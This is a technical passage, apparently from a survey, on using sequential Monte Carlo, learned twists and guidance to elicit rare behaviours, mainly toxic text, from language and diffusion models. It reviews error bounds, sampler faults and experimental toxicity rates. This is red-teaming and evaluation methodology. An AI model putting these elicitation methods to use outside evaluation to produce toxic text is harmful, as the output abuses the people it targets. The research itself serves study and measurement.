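| B | My neighbour told me about | 0.1% | 5% | 0.2 |
| C | My neighbour never listens to | 0.2% | 10% | 0.4 |
| D | My neighbour is such a | 1.6% | 80% | 3.2 |

The effective sample size has fallen to 1.5, so we resample. A likely result is three copies of D and one of C, which raises the average chance of a toxic ending from 0.5% to 1.25%. The average rises because we have dropped A and B, not because any text has become more toxic.

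The four survivors now continue independently for a few more tokens. One copy of D takes a nasty turn and the others don't:

| Particle | Twist before | Twist now | Weight (now ÷ before) | Share of the weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, first copy | 1.6% | 12% | 7.5 | 86% | 3.4 |
| D, second copy | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.25 | 3% | 0.1 |
| D, third copy | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.5 | 6% | 0.2 |
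| C | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 6% | 0.2 |

The third copy of D and the copy of C have the same weight, even though the copy of D is eight times as likely to end badly. The equal weights are correct because the previous round already favoured D over C by a factor of eight. Weighting by the current twist instead of the ratio would count that advantage twice.

With only four particles, another round of resampling brings the average chance of a toxic ending to about 10%, up from 0.3% at the start. But all the toxic texts we find will probably begin with the same words, and we would need more runs to find the other ways the model insults neighbours.

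### How many particles are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a guarantee for the simple version, in which the base model is the proposal. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a text of H tokens and N particles, the error is at most

√( H² × C_act × (1 + C_χ²) / N )

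C_act is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token above the base model's. C_χ² measures the twist's error in estimating the distribution of partial texts, and is zero for a perfect twist. The cost therefore grows only with the square of the length, whereas the cost of plain importance sampling could grow exponentially.

The bound is far too cautious for practical use. For 50 tokens, a perfect twist and a C_act of 10, the bound requires 2.5 million particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, while experiments typically use between 4 and 128. Still, it includes the right quantities. Golowich and colleagues gave a small language model one prompt and used sequential Monte Carlo to imitate its output under a different prompt, which they could also sample directly for comparison. The sampler's error rose with the inaccuracy of the twist and with a proxy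 for C_act.

The twist has to be quite accurate if texts are long. A perfect twist value always equals the average of the values one step later. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) call the largest relative violation of this rule the Bellman error, ε. They prove that the worst-case computation of any sampler over T steps grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With 50 steps, this factor is about 2 for an error of 2%, 24 for an error of 10%, and 740,000 for an error of 50%. But if ε is at most of order 1/T, sequential Monte Carlo needs only polynomial time.

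Test results are more encouraging. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) found that the quality of the approximation levelled off at around 10 to 25 particles. This number may not carry over to rare behaviours, because the tests combined the distributions of language models, which is a different kind of target from a one-in-300 event. The quality measure was also an estimate of the normalising constant computed from the sampler's own particles. Golowich and colleagues warn that such estimates are guaranteed to be informative only if the sampler is already accurate.

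They also compared sequential Monte Carlo with best-of-n on 500 mathematics problems, using 32 particles or draws and 100 runs per problem, and found it at least as accurate on the vast majority of them. However, using the same number of particles and draws doesn't equalise the computation. Sequential Monte Carlo also has to judge partial solutions, and the network that did this had 7 billion parameters, several times as many as the model that wrote them. Best-of-n needs this network only for finished solutions.

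Oddly, a sharper twist, which matched the correct distribution less well, often led to more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that it removes wrong partial solutions more effectively but loses some kinds of correct ones. This loss hardly matters for a mathematics problem, where one correct answer is enough, but it would matter to someone who wants to know all the ways a model can be toxic.

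### Feynman-Kac steering for diffusion models

In a masked diffusion model, each particle is a text with holes rather than an unfinished sentence, and the model fills some of the holes at each step. Singhal and colleagues adapt the three steps to this process and call the method Feynman-Kac steering, after a mathematical framework for reweighting random paths. At each check, they multiply each particle's weight by a number called a potential, and then resample.

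The potentials can take almost any form, as long as their product along the whole path equals exp(λ r), where r is the score of the finished text. They compare three forms:

- The difference form uses exp(λ × the change in score since the last check), so it favours texts that are improving.
- The max form uses exp(λ × the highest score so far).
- The sum form uses exp(λ × the total of all scores so far).

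The difference form has the right product automatically, up to a constant that is the same for every particle. For the other two, the last potential divides out everything that the earlier ones put in. Suppose a particle scores 0.2 at the first check and 0.9 at the second, and the finished text scores 0.6. If we count the fully masked text as 0, the exponents (in units of λ) are as follows:

| Form | First check | Second check | Finished text | Total |
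|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Max | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sum | +0.2 | +1.1 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

All three forms have the same total, so they target the same distribution. With few particles they behave differently, because a correction at the end can't bring back texts that the sampler dropped earlier. The max and sum forms continue to favour a text that scored well early in every later round, while the difference form gives a text no further credit once it has reached the highest possible score. In tests on image models, the max form produced the images that followed the prompts best, but Singhal and colleagues note that these images can be less varied than those from the difference form.

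To score a text with holes, they run an ordinary classifier on the model's current prediction of the complete text. This prediction is unreliable early in the process. The network gives separate probabilities for each hole, so words filled in at the same time may not fit together. Checking after every step also wastes computation, because the text changes little between steps. In their experiments on text quality, they checked MDLM's particles every 20 steps out of 1,000.

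A single prediction may also be atypical. Drawing several predictions per particle and combining their scores reduces this problem, and it helped in the toxicity experiments. Singhal and colleagues take the logarithm of the average of exp(r) and multiply it by λ. This matches the ideal twist only at λ = 1; for other values, the average should be of exp(λ r).

When the scores are log-probabilities, the formula can differ hugely from the ideal twist. For example, one particle might have four predicted texts, of which the classifier rates one as 99% likely to be toxic and three as almost certainly harmless, while a second particle has four texts rated at 25% each. The average probability is about 25% for both, so the formula gives them nearly equal weight. At λ = 10, the ideal twist would give the first more than 200,000 times as much weight as the second, because only the first has a good chance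 of producing a clearly toxic text. The final potential keeps the target correct, but a sampler with eight particles may well have dropped the better particle by then.

In protein design, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* that making more predictions per particle led to higher rewards but increased running time proportionally. The extra time is tolerable when the scorer is a small toxicity classifier, but prohibitive when the scorer is slow.

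### Learning the twist and the proposal

The alternative is to do the computation once, by training a network to predict the twist. An older method called FUDGE generates many texts with the base model, scores them, and trains the network to predict each score from the beginning of the text. With a 0.3% base rate, however, about 997 out of 1,000 training texts are harmless, so the network learns least about the harmful texts, which are the most important ones.

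Zhao and colleagues developed contrastive twist learning to deal with this. It trains the twist, ψ, on two groups of partial texts. The positive group contains beginnings of texts from the tilted distribution. The negative group contains beginnings from the distribution that the current twist implies, which is the base model's probabilities multiplied by ψ. Each training step raises log ψ on the positive group and lowers it on the negative group. When the two groups have the same distribution, the changes cancel and the twist is correct.

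This procedure minimises the mass-covering KL divergence at every text length, because an early twist value that is far too low would make the sampler drop beginnings that could have led to good examples.

Training the twist requires positive texts, which are what we lack. If the behaviour is not too rare, rejection sampling can supply them, and the trained twist then greatly reduces the compute needed for later sampling. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues run sequential Monte Carlo with the unfinished twist and weight the completed texts by their true scores. The positive texts improve as the twist does. But if the first million texts contain neither the behaviour nor a near miss, the network has nothing to learn from.

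Kim and colleagues apply the idea to masked diffusion, where each positive text provides more examples. Masking random parts of a finished toxic text gives a valid positive example for any stage of the process, and they can repeat this with the same text as often as they like. Running their trained twist adds less than 5% to the computation needed to run the base model once.

A twist can also improve the proposal. So far, the sampler has drawn each token from the base model and copied the text when a nasty word came up by chance. It can instead multiply the base model's probability for each possible next token by the twist for the text that would result. For example, after "My neighbour is such a", the base model might give "kind" a probability of 10% and "pig" 0.1%. If the twist, here the chance of a toxic text, is 0.05% after "kind" and 90% after "pig", the products are 0.00005 and 0.0009.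 The base model chooses "pig" one-hundredth as often as "kind", but the new proposal chooses it 18 times as often.

This proposal makes the weights at the next step less variable than any other proposal would. If the twist were perfect, a single particle would produce exact samples from the tilted distribution. The twist network must output values for all 50,000 or so possible tokens at once, which is how Zhao and colleagues build theirs. At the last token, using the real classifier in the proposal would mean running it on the finished text for every possible token, so they choose the token using the network's approximation and then correct the weight with the classifier's actual score.

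For diffusion models, the corresponding problem arises at every step, because each step can lead to a vast number of texts. *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (Ou, Pani and Li, 2025) offers two approximations. One treats words as points in a continuous space and uses the gradient of the reward, which measures how the score would change if the text moved slightly in each direction. A single gradient computation is enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement, but it requires access to the classifier's internals. Kim and colleagues add that the technique used to get gradients through discrete words often makes the gradients biased and unstable.

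The other approximation is a trained proposal network. A perfect proposal would give all its samples the same weight, so Ou and colleagues train the network to make the log weights vary as little as possible. In small synthetic tests, sequential Monte Carlo with this proposal achieved the highest rewards and came closest to the correct distribution, though its samples were less diverse.

They also raise the tilt strength gradually during sampling, so that unreliable early scores have less influence. For partly masked texts, however, they average the predicted rewards before exponentiating. This undervalues a text with a small chance of a very high score, and early in sampling, most texts that end up showing a rare behaviour have only a small chance of doing so.

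### When only the last words decide

Everything so far depends on early signs of the behaviour, which may be absent. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the last token, and the base model produces the decisive token 0.3% of the time whatever came before. The ideal twist is then 0.3% for every unfinished text, so all weights are equal and resampling gives no benefit. With the base model as the proposal, eight particles find a case 2.4% of the time, the same as best-of-8. In the bound by Golowich and colleagues, C_act reaches 333, because the target must raise the probability of the decisive token from 0.3% to 100%.

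A proposal that takes the candidates for the last token into account can help, because it selects the decisive token directly. A better twist can't, since the current one is already perfect. Another option is to write one opening and redraw only the last token. For a text of 50 tokens, this takes about 380 token draws on average until the first success, compared with almost 17,000 when each text is written from the beginning. However, all the cases found this way share the same opening, and we have to know in advance which token is decisive.

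In other cases, the early signs exist but the available score doesn't reflect them. Suppose a behaviour requires a particular sequence of five tokens, each with a probability of 1%, and the classifier's score rises only when the sequence is complete. Blind search needs about 10 billion attempts. With a twist whose score rises after each correct token, we could find the sequence one token at a time, in around 100 draws per token, or 500 in total. Zhu and Lu use the same principle in their worst case, where they hide the favoured texts among exponentially many paths. They prove that without useful intermediate scores, any sampler that works by drawing next tokens needs computation that grows exponentially with length.

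Masked diffusion is less exposed to this problem when a single word determines whether the behaviour occurs. The model fills in words in random order, so the last word of the text is as likely to appear early in the process as late. Once that word appears, the classifier can detect it and the model can write the rest of the text to fit. If the behaviour depends on how several words combine, signs of it may still appear late in the process.

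Toxic text probably lies between these extremes. Many insults can be predicted several words ahead, from phrases such as "is such a". Others come at the end of a friendly sentence, which is scored as harmless early on. A sampler with only a few particles is likely to drop such sentences before they reach the insult, so its output will contain too many texts that sound hostile from the first word.

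## How far practical samplers stray from the tilted distribution

Premise 2, that the sampler comes close to the exact tilt, is hard to check because nobody can list the texts of the tilted distribution and compare them with the sampler's output. A sampler can err by producing texts that the target would hardly ever produce or by leaving out texts that the target would produce often, and no single number measures both errors equally well.

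### Measuring the distance in both directions

The sampler described earlier neglects four of five kinds of toxic text. If the five kinds are equally common in the target, and the sampler writes one of them 99% of the time and each of the others 0.25% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.54 nats averaged over the sampler's texts and 3.19 nats averaged over the target's. A different sampler might imitate the target perfectly half the time and write harmless text the other half. Its divergence is only 0.69 nats averaged over the target's texts, but infinite averaged over its own, because the target never writes harmless text.

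For a sampler q and the tilted distribution p_λ, the two divergences are

KL(q‖p_λ) = average over q of [ln q(x) − ln p(x) − λ r(x)] + ln Z

KL(p_λ‖q) = average over p_λ of [ln p(x) + λ r(x) − ln q(x)] − ln Z

KL(q‖p_λ) is large when the sampler q produces outputs that the target p_λ would not, and KL(p_λ‖q) is large when q misses kinds of output that p_λ would produce. If we can compute q(x), the only unknown in either log ratio is ln Z, which Zhao and colleagues bound from above and below.

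The lower bound comes from ordinary sequential Monte Carlo. Multiplying the average weights from each step gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average across runs. The average logarithm of a noisy number is lower than the logarithm of its average, so the mean of the log estimates falls below ln Z. For the upper bound, the program places one exact sample from the target among the particles and guarantees it a copy at every resampling step. This inflates the estimates enough to raise the mean of their logarithms above ln Z.

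The two bounds converge as the number of particles grows. The gap between them is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the target and the distribution of a single text returned by the sampler, so a small gap means the sampler is accurate.

For example, if the score is yes-or-no and the base rate is 0.3%, the true ln Z is −5.81. With plain sampling, one exact toxic text and 99 draws from the base model give an upper bound of −4.41, which would correspond to a base rate of 1.2%. With 9,999 draws, the upper bound is within 0.02 of the true value. The lower bound is formally minus infinity for any number of draws, because a batch may contain no toxic text, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

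The certificate requires finding that exact sample first, usually by rejection sampling. When a behaviour is too rare to find by brute force, only the lower bound is left, and it can mislead. For example, a sampler that never finds one kind of insult may produce estimates of Z that agree closely but are all too low.

### The TinyStories experiment

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues applied these bounds to the search described earlier for stories above a 99% toxicity threshold. The search used TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters. They obtained the exact samples for the upper bound by rejection sampling, which could need hundreds of thousands of draws.

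Importance sampling from the base model generally found no qualifying story, so its lower bound was useless. Sequential Monte Carlo with a learned twist did better even when the base model remained the proposal, and its upper and lower bounds met with enough particles. When the twist also shaped the proposal, the bounds met with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no visible difference because the proposal already incorporated what the twist had learned.

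Zhao and colleagues then compared ways of training a proposal, this time weighting each story by the classifier's probability that it is toxic. This is the λ = 1 tilt with the log of that probability as the reward. The figures below are for single draws from each proposal, without resampling or reweighting.

| Training method | KL(q‖p_λ), nats | KL(p_λ‖q), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 |
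| Distributional policy gradient (DPG) | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, came first on KL(q‖p_λ), which is the quantity it minimises here. It rarely wrote stories that were unlikely under the target, but its higher divergence in the other direction means that it gave too little probability to some stories that belonged there. The shortfall was moderate. A typical story from the target was about 3.7 times less likely under PPO than under the target, compared with 2.9 times for the contrastive method (the exponentials of 1.32 and 1.07). Choosing a method by KL(q‖p_λ) alone would therefore favour PPO, which is a poor choice if the aim is to find every kind of toxic story.

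FUDGE, which learns from the base model's mostly harmless texts, was worse in both directions. A typical story it generated was about 26 times more likely under FUDGE than under the target.

For toxic stories, premise 2 held fairly well, and weighting several draws would bring the samples closer still. But the model was tiny and the behaviour was easy to recognise. In a harder test, the sampler had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into 10 given tokens. The best method, DPG, had divergences of 13.27 and 4.90 nats, and PPO had 19.37 and 14.07. The contrastive method, which had done well on toxicity, had 23.93 and 8.87, so a sampler's accuracy needs to be checked for each new target.

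### Over-optimising a correct reward

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that a sampler can produce samples that score highly but look wrong, even when the reward is perfectly correct.

Guidance steers diffusion models that produce continuous data such as images. At every step, it pushes each unfinished sample in the direction that most increases the logarithm of the ideal twist, rather than copying and dropping particles. Programs estimate the twist by generating k possible endings and averaging exp(λ r) over them. They often use a very small k because each ending takes extra computation.

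With k = 1, the logarithm of exp(λ r) is λ r, so the program pushes the unfinished sample to improve its average ending. The exact tilt instead uses the average of exp(λ r), which depends mostly on the best endings. A sample with many possible endings can already reach some good ones, so the exact tilt moves it less than the program does.

In the simplest case, the base model produces a number from a bell curve with variance σ (not σ²), and the reward r is minus the squared distance from an optimum. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(λ r) gives another bell curve, with variance σ/(1 + 2λσ) and a mean that has moved a fraction 2λσ/(1 + 2λσ) of the way to the optimum. Dandapanthula and Boffi also solve the one-ending version exactly, under a noise schedule that makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise. The table compares the two at λσ = 1. For the last two rows, we place the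 optimum one standard deviation from the original mean.

| | Exact tilt | Guidance with one ending |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, as a share of σ | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| Movement of the mean towards the optimum | 0.67 of the way | 1.08 of the way |
| Average reward (base model: −2σ) | −0.44σ | −0.14σ |
| KL divergence from the base model (nats) | 0.44 | 1.15 |

The guided samples score better than samples from the exact tilt, but they are more than twice as far from the base model, have lost most of their variety and have overshot the optimum. Reducing λ would not fix this, because an exact tilt of any strength never moves the mean past the optimum.

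Using more endings helps little. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that samples guided with k endings stay within a constant times √(ln k) of those guided with one. Going from 8 endings to 64 raises this limit by only 41%. The constant depends on λ and σ, so the theorem doesn't determine how much eight endings help in a given case. In their test on a single bell curve, however, using more endings did not fix the problem.

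Their remedy, called reward damping, weakens the push while the outcome is still uncertain. Let time t run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished sample). The program replaces λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ σ_t), where σ_t = σ(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ)

Here σ_t is the variance among the possible final samples at time t. With λ = σ = 1, the strength starts at a third of λ, reaches half of λ at the midpoint and the full λ at the end. This schedule is exact for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and it needs no extra computation. For real data the right σ is unknown, so it has to be tuned by hand.

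Dandapanthula and Boffi compared ordinary and damped guidance on FLUX.1, a large image generator, using a reward for blue pixels. Ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance turned the fox's sweater and the background blue and left the fox orange. In another test, the reward was a vision model's confidence that a neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". Average confidence was 78% without guidance, 63% with ordinary guidance and 83% with damped guidance. Each average comes from only 20 images, but ordinary guidance may have lowered the score by pushing too hard.

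### Choosing between distant groups

Damping corrects the push within one cluster of outputs, but it cannot make the sampler leave for a better cluster far away. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for a base model whose outputs form two equal bell curves, centred on a positive number and its negative. Negative outputs have reward −R and all others have reward 0.

- The exact tilt produces a nonnegative output with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), which is 99.3% at λR = 5.
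- Guidance produces one with probability 50%, however many endings it averages over.
- Best-of-n on the guided samples produces one with probability 1 − 2^(−n).

Guidance fails when the reward has only two values, because it follows the reward's slope, and such a reward is flat everywhere except at the jump. In a simulation at λR = 5, guidance landed on the higher-reward side 50.2% of the time. Choosing the better of two samples raised this to 74%, and choosing the best of eight raised it to 99.6%.

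Best-of-n finds the right cluster here, but it doesn't sample from the tilted distribution either. At λR = 1, the exact tilted distribution would put 73% of its samples on the better side, but best-of-8 would still put 99.6% there.

How much of this carries over to text depends on the sampler. Resampling needs no slopes. It can copy a particle on the better side as soon as a preview of the finished text shows the difference, and with correct weights, errors in the twist cancel by the end. Guidance alone has no such correction. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) adds one by weighting each guided sample at every step, based on how likely the unguided model was to make the same move. The paper proves that estimates of a rare event's probability are then correct on average, however bad the guidance. Bad guidance still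 makes the weights very unequal, so the estimate from any single run can be far off.

### A missing term in the weights

This protection disappears if the weights are wrong. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) identifies such a mistake in an algorithm from a 2025 tutorial by Uehara and others. Nested sequential Monte Carlo draws several candidates for each particle's next step, picks one with probability proportional to that candidate's weight, and gives the particle the average weight of all the candidates. A candidate's weight should be the twist after the step divided by the twist before it, but the tutorial's version left out the division.

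Without the division, the sampler counts an early advantage again at every check, as the four-particle example showed. Suppose two finished toxic texts should have the same final weight, but at each of three successive checks one had a 10% chance of ending toxic and the other had a 1% chance. The tutorial's weights favour the first text by a factor of ten at each check, or 1,000 in total. Using more particles doesn't help, since they only approximate the wrong distribution more precisely.

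Yadala Chanchu and colleagues ran both versions on MDLM at λ = 10, with eight particles and eight candidates each. The steering classifier labelled 20% of the uncorrected version's texts toxic and 70% of the corrected version's, while a held-out classifier gave 16% and 56%. With four candidates per particle, increasing the particles from four to eight lowered the uncorrected version's rate from 13% to 3%. Extra particles should reduce random error, so this drop is good reason to suspect that the weights are wrong. The missing division may not fully explain the low rates, though. On its own it favours texts that look toxic early, and it isn't obvious why that would leave so few toxic texts at the end.

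A faulty sampler can therefore also make a behaviour look harder to elicit than it is. Here the researchers changed only the weights, not the classifier.

### Many copies of one text

Even correct weights can leave a run with very little variety. Suppose one of eight particles scores 0.5 higher than the other seven, which are tied. At λ = 1, it has 19% of the total weight. At λ = 10, it has 95%, and resampling has a 69% chance of producing eight copies of it. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* proves that this probability approaches one as λ grows, provided a single particle has the highest score.

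The same paper measures the loss on images. On one set of prompts, Feynman-Kac steering cut the average visual difference between four images from 0.66 to 0.31 with the FLUX.1 model, and from 0.71 to 0.25 with SANA. Some of this drop would occur even with an exact sampler, because tilting towards better-scoring images makes them less varied than the base model's. But the four images came from a single run, so they may share ancestors, and images from separate runs would probably differ more.

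The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, does not detect this loss because it depends only on the weights. Ordinary resampling makes all weights equal, which sets the effective sample size to its maximum. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, therefore count how many of the original particles still have descendants at the end. On school mathematics problems, they steered two diffusion language models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, using each model's own confidence. Out of 16 original particles, an average of 5.2 had surviving descendants with LLaDA-1.5 and only 1.1 with Dream-7B.

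Some of this loss is due to chance. If 16 particles have equal weights and the program independently draws 16 replacements from them, it misses each particle with probability (15/16)^16, or about 36%. On average, nearly six of the 16 disappear.

Ahmadi and colleagues change the resampling in two ways. First, they no longer force the weights to be equal. Heavy particles split into copies that share the weight, medium ones stay unchanged, and light ones survive with a probability proportional to their weight. Second, they raise any weight below 1/16 of the largest to that level before resampling. With LLaDA-1.5, the number of survivors rose from 5.2 to 10.0, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16 rose from 91% to 94%. With Dream-7B, survivors rose from 1.1 to 4.4 and the share of problems from 79% to 90%.

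The new resampling rule leaves the target distribution unchanged, but the minimum weight distorts it by giving low-scoring texts too much weight. This is reasonable when one correct answer is enough, but a study of the model's own distribution should use the rule without the minimum or correct for it.

Copies can also diverge after resampling. Subedi and colleagues follow resampling with random moves that preserve the target distribution, a step called rejuvenation. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) does the same for language models by proposing a changed version of a text and accepting or rejecting it according to its probability under the target. In plain masked diffusion, copies can differ only in the positions that were still masked when they were made. More particles would help too, but *Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors* (2026) notes that graphics-card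 memory limits how many can run at once.

The safest way to collect rare outputs is to run the sampler many times and keep one text from each run. The bounds of Zhao and colleagues also apply to a single returned text, so a sampler can pass their test and still return 16 near-copies when someone keeps every particle. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues found that the share of distinct word pairs fell only from 74% with best-of-n to about 71% with their particle methods, but they drew their continuations independently, so this result is little evidence about copying within a run.

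### Telling a sampler fault from a reward fault

Suppose a sampler often returns garbled insults that score highly. If the exact tilted distribution would produce them just as often, the problem is the reward; otherwise it is the sampler.

When the probabilities under both the base model and the sampler are available, we can test a single text. An exact sampler would produce each text x with probability p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z, where p(x) is its probability under the base model. Suppose the base model writes a particular garbled insult with probability 10^-40, Z is 0.003 and exp(λ r(x)) is 1. The correct probability is then about 3 × 10^-38. If the sampler produces the insult with probability 10^-33, it does so about 30,000 times too often, and improving the classifier won't fix that. If exp(λ r(x)) were 30,000 and Z the same, 10^-33 would be the correct probability, and any problem would lie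 in the score rather than the sampler.

For masked diffusion, where p(x) is hard to compute, we can compare a group of texts from the fast sampler with a group of exact samples. Rejection sampling can produce the exact samples if we choose a fairly common behaviour, a short text or a weaker tilt. If 5 of 100 exact samples are garbled and 40 of 100 from the fast sampler are, most of the garbling comes from the sampler. This test should use the same reward and code as the real experiment so that it also exposes mistakes like the missing division.

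Increasing the number of particles takes less work but is a less conclusive check. If the weights are correct, sampler errors shrink as particles are added, while texts that the exact tilt favours remain or become more common. If nothing changes, the reward may be at fault, but the weights may also be wrong or the guidance may be following too few endings.

A held-out classifier checks the steering classifier's scores, not how closely the sampler follows the tilted distribution. In the bell-curve example, even a perfect classifier would have accepted the guided samples. If the held-out classifier rejects texts that the steering classifier rates highly, at least one of them is wrong about those texts, but the exact tilt might hardly ever have produced them. If both classifiers accept the texts and the texts are all alike, the sampler or an excessive λ is a more likely cause than a classifier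 error.

The two faults can also compound each other. One-ending guidance at λσ = 1 shrinks the variance as much as an exact tilt about three times as strong would. This pushes samples to scores that the intended tilt would seldom reach, where the classifier may be much less reliable. It therefore makes sense to test the sampler on a case with known answers before retraining the classifier.

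## Toxic text experiments: frequency and fluency

The three main studies of toxicity steering in diffusion language models all raised the share of toxic texts from less than 1% to about 70% or more. Each used MDLM and the same 15 short, innocuous prompts, such as "Once upon a time", "The book" and "The year is 1910." The studies also share both the steering classifier and the held-out classifier, so a quirk of either would affect all three. Unlike the TinyStories experiment, they have no exact samples for comparison. They instead report how often each classifier labels the texts toxic, the perplexity under GPT2-XL, and the percentages of distinct words, word pairs and word triples (Dist-1/2/3).

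### Resampling with the base model's own words

Singhal and colleagues generated 20 continuations of 50 tokens for each prompt, or 300 texts per setting. They used the difference form of Feynman-Kac steering with λ = 10 and returned only the highest-scoring particle of each run. At each of the 50 checks, they scored four provisional completions, or previews, of every MDLM particle, or 16 in the strongest setting.

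| Model and method | Particles | Toxic (steering classifier) | Toxic (held-out classifier) | Perplexity | Dist-1/2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, unsteered | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 79.2 | 56/91/94 |
| MDLM, best-of-8 | 8 | 3.7% | 10.3% | 89.5 | 58/91/93 |
| MDLM, steered | 4 | 22.0% | 28.3% | 72.6 | 55/88/92 |
| MDLM, steered, 16 previews | 4 | 47.0% | 47.7% | 78.8 | 57/89/92 |
| MDLM, steered | 8 | 52.3% | 43.3% | 77.8 | 56/88/91 |
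| MDLM, steered, 16 previews | 8 | 69.7% | 57.3% | 65.7 | 56/87/90 |
| SSD-LM, unsteered | 1 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 21.9 | 46/82/91 |
| SSD-LM, gradient guidance | 1 | 18.0% | 20.0% | 39.5 | 52/88/93 |
| SSD-LM, best-of-8 | 8 | 5.3% | 10.7% | 22.6 | 46/82/91 |
| SSD-LM, steered | 8 | 27.0% | 27.3% | 23.8 | 46/83/92 |
| SSD-LM, steered, retrained classifier | 8 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 26.2 | 45/83/91 |

These figures come from the January 2025 version of the paper. Its text gives a held-out rate of 47.7% for eight MDLM particles with four previews, but the table lists that rate for four particles with 16 previews.

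In the strongest setting, the steering classifier labelled 209 of 300 MDLM texts toxic, up from one without steering. Best-of-8 produced 11, close to the seven expected from the base rate. Both methods develop eight texts for each one they return, so steering produces more toxic texts because it acts on scores before the texts are finished. But with eight particles, 50 checks and 16 previews, it requires 6,400 classifier runs per returned text, compared with eight for best-of-8.

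The set-up also gave the sampler unusually fine control. MDLM generates blocks of 1,024 tokens, here over 1,000 steps, and Singhal and colleagues kept only the first 50 tokens. The model filled in about one of those 50 tokens between checks, which came every 20 steps, so the sampler could adjust after almost every word.

Better information about unfinished texts raised the toxic rate about as much as more particles did. With four MDLM particles, increasing the previews from 4 to 16 raised the rate from 22% to 47%, while doubling the particles instead raised it to 52%. For SSD-LM, the researchers retrained the classifier to recognise toxicity in noisy, half-finished text, using 26,000 toxic and 26,000 harmless web texts. With eight particles, this raised the toxic rate from 27% to 39%.

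### Steering the choice of words

Ou and colleagues used their gradient-based and trained proposals to change how the sampler picks each word. They generated 300 texts of 100 tokens in 100 steps, with four previews per particle and a tilt strength that rose gradually to λ = 5. They also tested SVDD, an older method that draws several candidates for the next state of a single text at each step and continues with a high-scoring one.

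| Method | Particles | Toxic (steering classifier) | Toxic (held-out classifier) | Perplexity | Dist-1/2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 121.1 | 56/92/96 |
| Gradient proposal alone | 1 | 58.0% | 58.3% | 216.7 | 58/93/96 |
| Trained proposal alone | 1 | 63.7% | 75.7% | 131.9 | 53/89/94 |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 6.3% | 16.7% | 127.4 | 56/91/96 |
| SVDD | 8 | 92.2% | 82.2% | 121.9 | 59/90/93 |
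| Resampling, base model as proposal | 8 | 26.7% | 40.0% | 132.3 | 57/92/96 |
| Resampling, gradient proposal | 8 | 95.0% | 86.3% | 132.1 | 57/92/96 |
| Resampling, trained proposal | 8 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 147.6 | 44/81/91 |
| Resampling, gradient proposal | 16 | 98.7% | 88.0% | 121.7 | 56/91/95 |
| Resampling, trained proposal | 16 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 114.2 | 40/79/90 |

A single particle with either proposal produced toxic text about 60% of the time, more than twice the rate of eight particles that sampled words from the base model. SVDD also sampled words from the base model, but it reached 92% because it selects among eight candidates at every step. It is therefore a greedy search for high scores, and nothing in its design keeps the results close to the tilted distribution.

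Resampling with the base model as proposal did much worse here than in the experiment by Singhal and colleagues. With eight particles, 27% of the texts were toxic, compared with 52% in their experiment. The texts here were twice as long, λ was half as large and there were a tenth as many steps. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it is hard to predict how well resampling will work from the number of particles alone.

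The trained proposal made every text toxic but reduced variety. Dist-1 fell from 56% to 44% with eight particles and to 40% with 16. One possible reason is that Ou and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 20 when they trained the proposal but used λ = 5 in the sampler's weights. The proposal therefore learned a stronger tilt than the sampler was meant to produce. The weights can correct this only if enough particles differ from one another.

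The paper gives two perplexities for the trained proposal with eight particles, 147.6 in its main table and 127.0 in an expanded one. In the expanded table, the perplexity and all three diversity figures match those for four particles, which looks like a copying error, so 147.6 is probably right.

### Longer texts and the cost of checking

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues compared ordinary resampling with the correctly weighted form of nested sampling. They used 50 steps, resampled at every step, and set λ = 10 on the classifier's log-probability. They generated ten continuations per prompt, or 150 texts, for each setting, and averaged the particle methods' rates over ten repetitions. The "fully adapted" version judges each particle by its candidate next steps before resampling, so when it copies a promising particle several times, the copies can continue from different candidates.

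| Method | Particles | Toxic (steering classifier) | Toxic (held-out classifier) | Perplexity (probably from other runs) | Dist-1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1 | 0.3% | not given | 85.3 | not given |
| Best-of-n, same computation as 4 particles | n | 2.2% | not given | 55.5 | not given |
| Ordinary resampling | 4 | 25% | 19% | 49 | not given |
| Nested | 4 | 39% | 31% | 42 | not given |
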